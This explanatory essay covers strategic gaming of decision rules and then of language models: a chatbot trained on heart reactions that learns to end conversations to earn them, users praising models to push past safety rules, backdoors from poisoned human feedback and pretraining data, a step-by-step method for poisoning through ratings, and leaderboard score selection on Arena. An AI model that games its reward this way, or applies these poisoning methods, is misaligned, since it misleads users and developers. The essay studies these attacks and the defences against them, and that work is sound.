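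Under this definition, a rule encourages improvement if the average improvement across applicants is positive, and encourages gaming otherwise. The definition is better suited to comparing rules than to judging individuals, because the average still rises if half the applicants learn and the other half fake. A rule that nobody responds to produces zero improvement, so it counts as encouraging gaming even though no one is gaming it.

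Miller and colleagues imagine a software company that prefers applicants who have contributed to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better programmers, or good programmers may simply contribute more. Past records could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions raises skill only in the first case.

Their proof generalizes this observation. Suppose a method could always find a rule that improves a chosen quality, or correctly report that none exists. Take two quantities that are directly linked, such as contributions and skill, and use the method to look for a rule that improves skill when people can change only their contributions. If it finds one, contributions affect skill; otherwise, skill affects contributions. Repeating the test for every link would reveal which quantities cause which, and observational data can't generally settle that. Any such method must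 therefore contain causal knowledge or find a way to get it. The argument assumes that changing a cause can always improve its effect in some way, which is true of a broad class of models but not all.

Miller and colleagues leave open the possibility of encouraging improvement, since experiments can supply the missing causal knowledge. According to *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), some later researchers assume part of the causal structure, while others use changes in the published rule as a kind of experiment.

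A rule can also encourage improvement even if what it measures doesn't cause quality. A test score doesn't make anyone knowledgeable, but people will learn the material if that is the easiest way to raise the score. A decision maker therefore needs to know both what causes quality and how hard each kind of change is.

### How people respond to published rules

Field evidence supports the prediction that people respond to a known rule. Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied a poverty score that Colombia used to decide who could receive welfare. Around the time local officials received the formula, an unusual number of households began to score just on the eligible side of the threshold. The effect was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials as well as applicants contributed to it. Daniel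 Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran a field experiment in Kenya in which people could earn money by changing how they used their phones. Rules that accounted for how hard each behavior was to change worked better than rules from standard machine learning.

The models also assume that people find the best response, which is a much stronger claim. Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh tested it online with 100 people in *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (2024). Each participant advised a relative on how to divide ten hours between the parts of a college application, such as a résumé and a cover letter. A chart showed the exact weight an AI system gave each part. The first four hours on any part added 5 points each, the next four added 2.5 each, and each further hour added 1.

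When there were two parts with similar weights, 21 of 27 participants found the best way to divide their time. When the weights were unequal, 5 of 24 did, and with four parts of unequal weight, 1 of 24 did. In the last group, participants gave the most important part about four hours too few on average, and 18 of them spent time on a LinkedIn profile when the best division gave it none. The task was hypothetical and participants were paid by the hour, so they had little reason to calculate carefully. But they had a complete and truthful account of the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) points out that real applicants may not fully understand either the rule or how their own qualities affect one another.

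Such errors can help or hurt the decision maker. An applicant with an honest score of 50 who needs 52 but fakes only one point spends 0.5 and still fails. Ebrahimi and colleagues show that an employer gains if the people who fall short in this way are mostly unqualified, and loses if they are mostly qualified.

Some applicants won't fake. If nobody fakes, a bar of 52 wrongly rejects everyone who scores 50 or 51. That makes 20 wrong decisions, as many as a bar of 50 produces when everyone fakes. If qualified and unqualified applicants are equally willing to fake, raising the bar to 52 improves accuracy only when more than half of them are willing. If qualified applicants are less willing than unqualified ones, the case for raising it is weaker.

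Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call this mistake over-defence. They also describe under-defence, in which applicants fake more than the model predicts, as someone with 49 might do by paying 1.5 to be sure of a job. They built a training method around three findings from behavioural economics: people dislike losses more than they like equal gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and give too much weight to small chances. On Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, a classifier trained to expect perfectly rational applicants was 78.5% accurate when the applicants were rational and 72.4% when they weren't. The new method was 81.5% accurate with the less rational applicants but only 75.3% with the rational ones.

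The improvement held for less rational applicants on all six datasets, but the researchers simulated the applicants' behaviour, so this is weak evidence that it would hold for real people. A method trained to expect certain biases should do well against simulated applicants who have similar ones. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (Lv, Mao and colleagues, 2026) has the same limitation. Its simulated applicants copy people like themselves whom the rule has already accepted. Copying is a plausible shortcut for someone who doesn't know the rule, and it resembles what the romance authors did, but nobody has yet measured how common it is.

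Employers also rarely know what faking costs applicants. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that needs neither these costs nor data unaffected by faking. It tries a rule, observes what people present and whether they turn out to be qualified, and adjusts the rule. For certain kinds of cost, its average loss over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed rule, given how people would have responded to that rule. In the paper's model, only unqualified applicants fake. The researchers reason that a spam filter is a poor one if it works only when honest senders disguise their emails too. The employer's bar of 52 has the same fault.

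### Keeping the rule secret

Secrecy can work very well for a while. Suppose the employer keeps the bar at 50, but applicants know only that it is equally likely to be 50, 51, 52 or 53. Faking a point lowers an applicant's payoff by 0.5 and raises the chance of acceptance by at most a quarter, so nobody fakes. The employer makes no mistakes and qualified applicants lose nothing, which is better than any published bar can achieve.

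Decision rules are hard to keep secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. If everyone who scores 50 gets in this year and nobody who scores 49 does, next year's applicants will know the cutoff. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders. In Colombia, local officials had the formula and were well placed to use it.

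Secrecy is also objectionable because people who lose a loan or a job to a hidden rule can't check whether it was applied correctly, argue that it is unfair, or find out what they could usefully improve. Hardt and colleagues note that regulation sometimes requires openness, and they hoped to design published rules that would perform about as well as secret ones.

In *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019), the legal scholars Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg argue that disclosure makes harmful gaming possible in fewer situations than defenders of secrecy claim. The risk depends on how closely the measured features are tied to the quality that matters, how easily applicants can change them, and whether the changes lead to wrong decisions. A lender could safely reveal that it rewards years of repaid loans, since the easiest way to build such a record is to repay loans. It would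 have more reason to keep secret its use of a feature such as the number of open accounts. Judging each feature separately is better than deciding for or against secrecy as a whole, though it requires the lender to know which features applicants can fake.

### Leaving some decisions to chance

A published rule can also discourage faking by making each extra point worth less. Suppose the employer accepts everyone with 50 or more and half of those with 49, chosen by lottery. A faked point raises anyone's chance of acceptance by at most 0.5, which is worth no more than the 0.5 it costs. If each point raised the chance by slightly less, faking would always lose money.

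The lottery wrongly accepts about five of the ten applicants with 49. A bar of 52 produces no mistakes, but the qualified applicants with 50 and 51 spend a total of 15 on faking. If each wrong decision counts as a loss of 1, the total loss is 5 under the lottery and 15 under the higher bar. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a wide class of cost functions, some rule under which nobody fakes always minimizes this total loss. The result can fail if the decision maker gives applicants' spending less weight than its own mistakes.

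Randomizing decisions can also improve accuracy when the threshold can't be raised. Braverman and Garg describe a population in which half the people score 1 and are unqualified, half score 2 and are qualified, and 2 is the highest possible score. Faking the extra point costs 0.5. Any rule without randomness ends up treating everyone the same, so it gets half the decisions right. Accepting all the high scorers and a random half of the low scorers gets 75% right, because the low scorers no longer gain by faking. But if faking takes almost no effort, as when applicants hide text in a CV for an AI screener, both groups must have almost the same chance of acceptance, and the rule is little more accurate than tossing a coin for everyone.

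A lottery's main weakness is that the decision maker has a reason to abandon it. Once nobody fakes, the employer sees everyone's honest score and would do better to reject all the applicants with 49. If applicants expect that, they start faking again. Braverman and Garg prove that any lottery more accurate than the best fixed rule has this problem, so it works only if something holds the decision maker to it. The law may also require the same outcome for applicants with identical records. And when many employers run lotteries, someone with 49 who applies to five of them has about a 97% chance of at least one offer.

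Braverman and Garg suggest making the information itself less precise, for example by limiting what decision makers can see. They give cases in which a noisier score makes a fixed rule more accurate and helps it treat groups more equally when some find it harder to fake a good score than others. A regulator could enforce such a limit more easily than it could check that every employer ran its lottery.

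### Audits and penalties

An audit raises the price of faking without raising the bar for honest people. Suppose a successful fake is worth 100 and costs 10, and that anyone who gets caught pays a penalty of 400 but keeps the gain. If the chance of detection is $p$, faking is worth

$$100 - 10 - 400p$$

on average. This is negative only if $p$ is more than 22.5%. Taking back the gain as well would lower the threshold to 18%, and doubling the penalty instead would lower it to 11.25%.

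Deterrence depends on the chance that a faker gets caught, which is lower than the share of applications the employer checks. If a check exposes three fakers in four, the employer has to check more than 30% of applications at random to deter faking. If checks also wrongly flag one in 50 honest applicants as fakers, checking 30% of applications will penalize about six in every thousand honest applicants. With a larger penalty, the employer can check fewer applications, but each mistake does more harm.

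The calculation also assumes that applicants know the chance of detection and treat a penalty of 400 as four times as important as a gain of 100. People who give too much weight to small risks would need less auditing, and people who are sure they won't get caught would need more. The penalty may also have less effect on applicants who can't pay it or are rich enough to barely notice it.

Audits work best against false statements that leave evidence, such as an invented job or an inflated income. They do much less about a padded essay or a shelf of unread books, because an auditor has nothing false to find. In those cases, the employer or school has to measure something harder to produce without the quality it wants.

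## Users who manipulate the feedback a model learns from

Because some developers train their models on users' ratings, people who use a chatbot may be able to change how it behaves, whereas job applicants usually can't change an employer's rule. Most people rate an answer only to show whether they liked it, but experiments suggest that a few hundred ratings intended to manipulate a small model can change how it answers some questions.

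### From a heart to a training reward

Meta's chatbot lets people press and hold a reply to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team turned these hearts into a reward at Meta. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team built a training set of a million replies, raised the share with hearts to 10%, and trained a reward model to estimate how likely a reply is to get a heart. Every reply without one counted as a negative example, although many users may have been happy with those replies.

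The team chose hearts partly because they correlated with continued use. When the share of hearts in a new user's first-day feedback was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same difference in thumbs-up ratings was associated with 5% higher odds. The reward model also predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

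Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three used weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight for hearts. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
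| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The model got the extra hearts by becoming more cheerful, using more exclamation marks, and ending conversations for no reason. People often add a heart as they leave, so replies containing "bye" had been twice as likely as the average reply to get one, and the model learned to say goodbye. In one example, it answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline and got lower safety scores.

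The team found that a lower weight on hearts kept the problem under control. It also suggested, but didn't test, counting hearts only when a reply scores well on helpfulness, so that a needless goodbye would earn no reward.

### Sincere and strategic ratings

The users who sent hearts were sincerely showing that they liked a reply, not gaming the system, but the model learned to earn hearts in ways that didn't make its answers better. Sincere ratings can mislead in other ways too. People rarely add a heart when a chatbot refuses a request, so Meta's reward model gave lower scores to some correct refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out such examples with a safety classifier, but this helped only marginally. They kept the data largely unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on the separate safety reward.

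A rating is strategic if the user gives it to change how the model behaves later, regardless of what they think of the answer. Strategic rating is a form of data poisoning, which is putting misleading examples or ratings in the data a model learns from. It is also input spoofing, because it gives the developer false evidence of what users like.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two large collections of chat logs for praise and complaints in users' follow-up messages. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read them, they found that users tended to praise a model for going along with an improper request. In logs from Chatbot Arena, many of these users were trying to get past the model's safety rules and praised it to encourage it to go further. They probably wanted to influence only that conversation,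 but a developer who trained a model on the logs would be rewarding it for giving in.

A developer can't tell from a thumbs-up alone which of these motives a user had. Liu and colleagues found that promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones can make a model worse. Using the content of complaints, and not just the fact that users had complained, helped with short questions but not with longer, harder ones.

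### What one user can teach a model

Many earlier experiments on poisoned feedback assumed that the attacker could write the model's answers as well as rate them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) studied an ordinary user who controls only the prompts and the ratings, while the model writes every answer. They mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and checked their results on Qwen 2.5-7B. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 10% were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of ordinary preferences.

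The researchers first measured what an attacker with direct access to the training data could do. After they inserted false statements into the data, the model chose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice trials and produced it in 93% of answers to open questions. Its score on TinyMMLU, a short test of general knowledge and reasoning, fell from 63.2% to 62.9%, so a developer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the attack.

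An ordinary user can't insert a falsehood into the model's answers and has to wait for the model to produce one. So the researchers used prompts that made the model about as likely to give a false answer as a true one, then upvoted the false answer.

An even split works best because a rating can only strengthen or weaken an answer that the model has already given. If the false answer almost never appears, the user has almost nothing to reward. If it nearly always appears, rewarding it changes little. Suppose a model has just two possible answers and gives the false one with probability $p$. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, the average push from each attempt is proportional to

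$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is 0.25 when the answers are equally likely and about 0.01 when the false one appears 1% of the time, so each attempt has roughly 25 times the effect in the first case. What the model learns from the user's odd prompts also has to generalize to normal questions, which isn't guaranteed.

After training, the model often chose the false answers in the multiple-choice tests. The first falsehood was that an invented animal exists. The model chose it 5% of the time before training and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the poisoned prompts had also included the test question. Its general test score stayed at around 60%.

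| What the ratings promoted | Multiple choice before | Multiple choice after | Open questions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% | 51% to 65% | Back to its original answers |
| False financial news | 34% | 80.7% | Back to its original answers |
| Code with a security flaw | Not reported | 53% | 60% |

The results are much weaker for open questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. On the animal and the financial news, the model kept to its original answers even after training on 5,000 examples, 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers 16% of the time. A modest shift in preference can be enough to change a multiple-choice answer, because the falsehood is one of only two options. In an open question, the model has to prefer the falsehood to everything else it might write. The insecure code is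 a worrying exception, and the researchers suggest this is because it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to make it accept a new fact.

The size of the effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, which learns directly from thumbs up and thumbs down. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers, the effect was 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. This is far smaller than with KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call the results comparable. It still shows that the weakness isn't confined to one method.

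### How much poisoned data is enough?

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. Two well-known results seem to conflict on whether an attacker must control a certain share of the data or a fixed amount of it to create one.

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, considered a dishonest RLHF rater who adds a trigger to harmful requests and marks the more harmful of two replies as better. When 0.5% of the comparisons (212) were poisoned, the reward model's accuracy at picking out the safer reply fell from about 75% to 44% if the trigger was present. Corrupting the finished chat model took much more poisoning, about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100.

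Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, poisoned the documents from which a model first learns language. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones more text, as developers normally do. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

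The settings differ in several ways:

| | Rando and Tramèr | Souly and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker supplies | Prompts and choices between replies | Whole documents, or prompts with answers |
| How the model learns from it | Through a reward model, then reinforcement learning | Directly, by learning to reproduce the text |
| Hidden behaviour | Complying with any harmful request | Mainly gibberish or a change of language |
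| Amount of clean data | About the same throughout | Varied widely |

The first two differences help explain why RLHF needed more poisoned data. During reinforcement learning, the rater can no longer write or judge the replies. The model has to produce harmful replies itself, and the corrupted reward model has to score them highly. Rando and Tramèr also suspect that RLHF tolerates bad labels because it has to work even when honest raters disagree, as they often do.

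The last difference means the results don't really conflict. Rando and Tramèr used one dataset, so 5% and 2,100 comparisons describe the same finding. Their experiment can't show whether a dataset ten times as large would need 2,100 poisoned comparisons or 21,000. They found that two passes through data with 3% poison worked less well than one pass with 5%, and took this as a sign that the share matters more than the number. But the second pass repeated the same examples, which isn't equivalent to adding new ones.

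Souly and colleagues found that when a model is fine-tuned on example answers, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs changes little as the clean data grows from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They didn't test RLHF, so nobody yet knows whether the number stays roughly fixed there too.

Experiments by Hillel and colleagues suggest that, at least on multiple-choice questions, the effect of poisoned ratings depends on their number rather than their share of the total. With only 100 poisoned ratings among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% before. The researchers explain that the poisoned ratings all push the model in one direction, while the ordinary ones are about other things and don't counteract them. If that is right, a developer can't rely on a large volume of ordinary ratings for protection and would need honest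 ratings on the same subject.

An attack that needs little data may still not last. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) treats these properties separately, as efficiency and persistence. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data gradually weakened one of their backdoors. They didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and they say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack.

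### Evidence from systems in use

These experiments show that certain training methods can go wrong when part of the data is hostile, but not that anyone has successfully attacked a deployed model. The researchers used fairly small, mostly open models and filtered out none of the poisoned data, whereas a company may discard suspicious ratings, give ratings little weight or test a new version before release. OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update shows that ratings from ordinary users may affect a commercial model, but nobody has suggested that those users planned it.

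There appears to be no public record of users deliberately changing a commercial language model through its rating buttons. Han and colleagues describe some user feedback as adversarial but don't report an attack that worked. This is only weak evidence that no attack has succeeded, since outsiders rarely learn how companies use ratings and a successful attack could easily go unnoticed.

Email spam filtering is a better-documented case. In 2018 Elie Bursztein, who led anti-abuse research at Google, wrote that spammers regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". He counted at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers had a financial motive, as would a company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products.

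### Paid raters who cut corners

Raters can spoil the data without intending to manipulate the model. Many are paid per task, so they earn more per hour if they skip the reading. They might click at random, always choose the longer answer, or give the work to a chatbot. In a small 2023 experiment, Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL estimated that 33% to 46% of the crowd workers used a language model for a summarising task.

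Raters who consistently take a shortcut, such as choosing the longer answer, can distort feedback more than raters who click at random. Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two similar answers 60% of the time, and the better one happens to be shorter. If a fifth of the raters click at random, the better answer still gets 58% of the votes. If that fifth always choose the longer answer instead, the better one gets only 48%. A reward model trained on many such comparisons would learn to reward length, even though no rater intended this.

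The usual checks are better at catching random clicking than at catching raters who take shortcuts. A company can mix in test questions with known answers, but a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass whenever the longer one is right. It can also compare raters with one another, but raters who share a shortcut will agree, while careful raters may disagree about a close call. The company could therefore dismiss the people who did the work properly. Some researchers have proposed payment and voting rules, including strategyproof forms of RLHF, that make honest answers the best strategy.

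Dividing the work between two people helps against both laziness and sabotage, but it costs more. In the public dataset that Rando and Tramèr used, one person chose each prompt and also ranked the two replies. They suggest giving these jobs to different people, so that a rater who plants a trigger in a prompt can't also rank the replies to it.

### Filters, account limits and averages

Filtering out poisoned ratings works only if they look unusual, and a false headline about the stock market looks much like a true one. Harmful requests don't reveal poisoning either, since safety training needs them, as Rando and Tramèr point out. Searching for the odd prompts in *LLM Hypnosis* could miss attacks that use other prompts, because Hillel and colleagues tried several wordings and found that the attack didn't depend on any one of them.

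Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute is easy and worth doing. With a limit of five, the 100 poisoned ratings in the financial news experiment would take 20 accounts instead of one. That would stop a casual individual but probably not a business, unless opening an account requires something hard to duplicate, such as a payment card. The limit also reduces the influence of honest people who rate many answers.

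Robust aggregation means combining ratings in a way that a few extreme ones can't easily distort. If 95 people rate an answer at around 2 out of 10 and five attackers give it 10, the average rises to about 2.4 but the median hardly moves. Robust aggregation is useful when many people rate the same answer, but in a private chat usually only one person sees each reply, so there are no other ratings to combine with theirs.

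Another defence is to limit how far any data can move the model. In the same example, a developer could pull the estimate towards zero by dividing the average by 1.25. The attackers would then shift it by 0.32 instead of 0.4. But if nobody attacked, the estimate would be 1.6 instead of 2, an error as large as the one the attackers caused without this defence.

*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) calculates how to make this kind of trade-off. It proves an upper limit, or certified bound, on the damage from any attacker within its model, including one who watches the system learn and adapts. This is a stronger guarantee than showing that a system survives a set of tested attacks. So far, usable bounds have been worked out only for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, which are far simpler than a chatbot. The bound also depends on an assumed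 probability that each piece of data is poisoned, so it no longer applies if an attacker can open enough accounts to exceed that probability.

### Groups that act together

Some groups change their data openly and for reasons many people would support. *Strategic Classification* treated applicants as individuals who respond to a company's rule. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) instead ask how a group can change the rule a company learns. Their main example is freelancers whose platform uses a model to sort résumés. The freelancers might agree to add a harmless mark to their résumés, such as an unusual character, and try to make the model associate it with a valuable skill.

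Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the data and $\xi$ the share of unaltered résumés that contain the mark anyway. Let $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measure how strongly the unaltered data favours some other label for résumés with the mark. If group members can change both their résumés and the labels, and the platform learns as well as possible from its data, the group succeeds at least this often:

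$$S(\alpha) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Suppose there are 30,000 résumés and $\Delta$ is 1. If one ordinary résumé in 10,000 contains the mark, about 30 altered résumés guarantee a 90% success rate. If one in 100 contains it, the same guarantee takes about 2,700. A rarer mark takes fewer altered résumés because the model learns from fewer ordinary résumés that contain it.

The researchers tested this on almost 30,000 résumés, training a language model more than 2,000 times to recognise ten technical skills. Fewer than 100 altered résumés were enough for near-perfect success. Freelancers often can't change the label a platform gives them, so the researchers also tested what happened when only people who already had the desired label added the mark. The group then needed a few hundred résumés to succeed. Although the résumés were real, the researchers altered them and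 trained the model themselves.

The formula also helps explain the different results on poisoned data. A secret trigger appears almost nowhere else, so a few examples can define it, however large the dataset. A group that wants to change how a model answers a common question must supply a certain share of the data about that question, because honest data counteracts its examples. This is only a plausible explanation, since the theory covers classifiers, not chatbots.

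*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) points out that a group can succeed even if the platform is protected against every individual account, and finds that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to groups. Groups can also interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that achieved nearly 100% of its aim alone could fall to almost 25% when a second group was active. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give bounds that each group can calculate with only partial knowledge of the others' size and plans.

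Organising people is often harder than changing the data, because each member has a reason to let others do the work, a problem economists call free-riding. Some groups still manage to organise. *Let's Influence Algorithms Together* (2024) studies fans who share what they know about platforms' algorithms and coordinate across several countries to influence them.

### The #DeclineNow campaign

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, who delivered food for DoorDash in Pennsylvania, noticed that when one driver turned down an order, the app offered it to another for slightly more money. In October 2019 they started a Facebook group called #DeclineNow, which urged drivers to refuse any order that paid less than $7, compared with DoorDash's minimum of $3. The group had 40,000 members by April 2021, according to Bloomberg News' *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

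The drivers' campaign worked through individual offers, because the app raised the price of each order they declined. No one has shown that it also poisoned training data. But it exploited the same kind of signal as a rating. DoorDash treated a refusal as evidence that the pay was too low, and a driver who would have taken $5 but held out for $7 made that evidence misleading. From DoorDash's point of view this was gaming, since the company wanted deliveries at a price drivers would really accept. The drivers had good reason not to share that goal, because low-paying orders often cost them money.

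The strategy requires a lot of discipline from drivers. Suppose an order starts at $3 and rises by 25 cents after each refusal. It reaches $7 only if 16 drivers in a row decline. This happens about 19% of the time if each driver has a 90% chance of declining, and about 85% of the time if the chance is 99%. Any driver offered the order can take it at the current price, and a driver who declines may get nothing.

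Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Decline Now*, model this conflict between the group and its members. They find that the strategy becomes less effective as the number of surplus drivers grows. Consistent with this, the law professor Veena Dubal told Bloomberg News that the company offered bonuses to new drivers, who wouldn't know about the campaign and would take the low-paying orders.

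The group enforced its $7 minimum by suspending members who questioned it, and some drivers complained of bullying. In response, DoorDash still allowed refusals but gave "Top Dasher" status to drivers who accepted at least 70% of offers. It also hid part of the tip so that drivers couldn't easily tell which orders paid badly. Members said they had raised pay across the country, but Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the effect.

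## Manipulating benchmarks and leaderboards

Users' votes on Arena also influence which models the public thinks are best. Developers who want a high ranking can publish only their best results, tune a model to voters' tastes or, in principle, rig the vote. Fixed benchmarks are also vulnerable because their questions and answers can end up in a model's training data.

### How votes become an Arena score

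Arena's voters don't know which two models wrote the answers they are comparing, and they can call a tie. Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rate players in sports and games. If two models have scores $R_A$ and $R_B$, it predicts

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 Arena points should win 64% of their battles. In November 2026, the first-place model led the second by seven points, so it should win only 51%. Reward models commonly use the same formula, but one point on their scale equals about 174 Arena points.

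Arena calculates the scores that best fit all the votes at once, counting a tie as half a win for each side. The scores can therefore be used to compare two models that were never matched directly. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A should be 200 points above C and beat it 76% of the time. This works only if the models' relative strengths stay roughly the same across kinds of prompts. An unchanged model that is good at code and bad at poetry will move up or down as visitors' interests change.

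### Publishing only the best score

Every Arena score is partly luck, because it depends on which visitors vote and what they ask. Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model under different code names. The model's true score is 1,400, and each measured score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two thirds of the copies should score within 10 points of 1,400. The chance that at least one scores above 1,410 is 82%, and the highest score will be about 1,415 on average. A developer who publishes only the highest score therefore gains about 15 points on average without improving the model.

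If the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard error $s$, the best of 10 scores exceeds the true score by about $1.5s$ on average, and the best of 27 by about $2s$. With a standard error of 10, the expected gains are:

| Identical copies tested | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

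Developers normally test different versions of a model, and some versions really are better. Suppose the true scores of ten versions have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement error is still 10. The best measured score will be about 34 points above the average version. By the same correction used for a noisy hiring test, about 27 of those points reflect a real preference among Arena's voters, and the other 7 are luck. Publishing the lucky part misleads everyone. The other 27 points are harder to judge, because a version that Arena's voters prefer may not be better for other people.

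### What *The Leaderboard Illusion* found

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that several large developers could test multiple private variants and choose which results to publish. Its researchers collected about 5,900 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. Based on the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's variants appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, and one version then took second place in the public ranking. Some attributions may be wrong, since models don't always answer such questions correctly. The researchers also couldn't see the private scores, so they couldn't tell how many points Meta gained by choosing among its variants.

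To estimate the possible gain, they simulated variants whose true scores averaged 1,200. Testing ten and keeping the best raised the score by about 100 points. That gain implies the variants' scores had a standard deviation of about 65 points. This is a wide spread for versions of one product, since a variant 65 points above the average would beat an average one 59% of the time.

The researchers also tried the tactic on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model that can interpret images. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. One pair is far too few to estimate a spread, but a 38-point gap would be typical if the standard deviation were about 34. The best of ten versions would then gain about 52 points, roughly half the gain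 in the simulation.

Private testing also gives developers data, because every battle sends them a real user's prompt. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimates that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, together received 29.7%. Old prompts help developers prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

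To find out how much this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a seven-billion-parameter model. All three received the same amount of training but different shares of Arena data. The researchers then tested them on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. An AI judge compared their answers to those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
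|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a test instead of a general skill. But training on real users' questions may also make a model better at answering such questions, and a multiple-choice test could easily miss that improvement. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data helps with Arena-like prompts, but much weaker evidence that it helps only with those.

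### Arena's reply and its current rules

Arena objected that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated that picking the best of 50 tests adds about 11 points when each test has 3,000 votes, and that this advantage disappears as new votes come in. That estimate is plausible for variants of equal quality. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the expected gain is about 14 points. Arena's estimate doesn't cover variants that differ in quality, where some of the gain is real and remains however many people vote.

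Arena also pointed out that the two copies of Aya-Vision-8B had overlapping confidence intervals, extending roughly 20 to 27 points on either side of their scores. The 17-point gap between them is well within what chance would produce. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only its best result is taking advantage of that chance variation.

Arena replied that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, unlike its live ranking, so the doubled win rate can't be read as a gain in Arena score. It also denied favouritism, saying that any developer could test as many variants as Arena's system could handle. The Decoder quotes the organisers as saying it is positive if testing helps developers give millions of people what they prefer.

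Both sides had an interest in the result. Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with Meta and Google for places on Arena. Arena's organisers depend on the reputation of their ranking. According to Arena, Cohere tested nine unreleased models in early 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. By the paper's own count, Cohere also tested more than either company, although four of its variants were part of the paper's experiments. These interests are a reason to check the claims, but they don't affect the arithmetic. Selection inflates scores by an amount that depends on noise and on how much the variants differ.

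Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets out the rules as of 30 April 2026. Developers may still test several private variants and withdraw any of them, and Arena shares the results only with the developer. If a developer releases a variant it has tested, Arena marks the score as preliminary until it collects enough new votes. A developer can't stop the testing of a public model once it begins, and Arena will publish the score.

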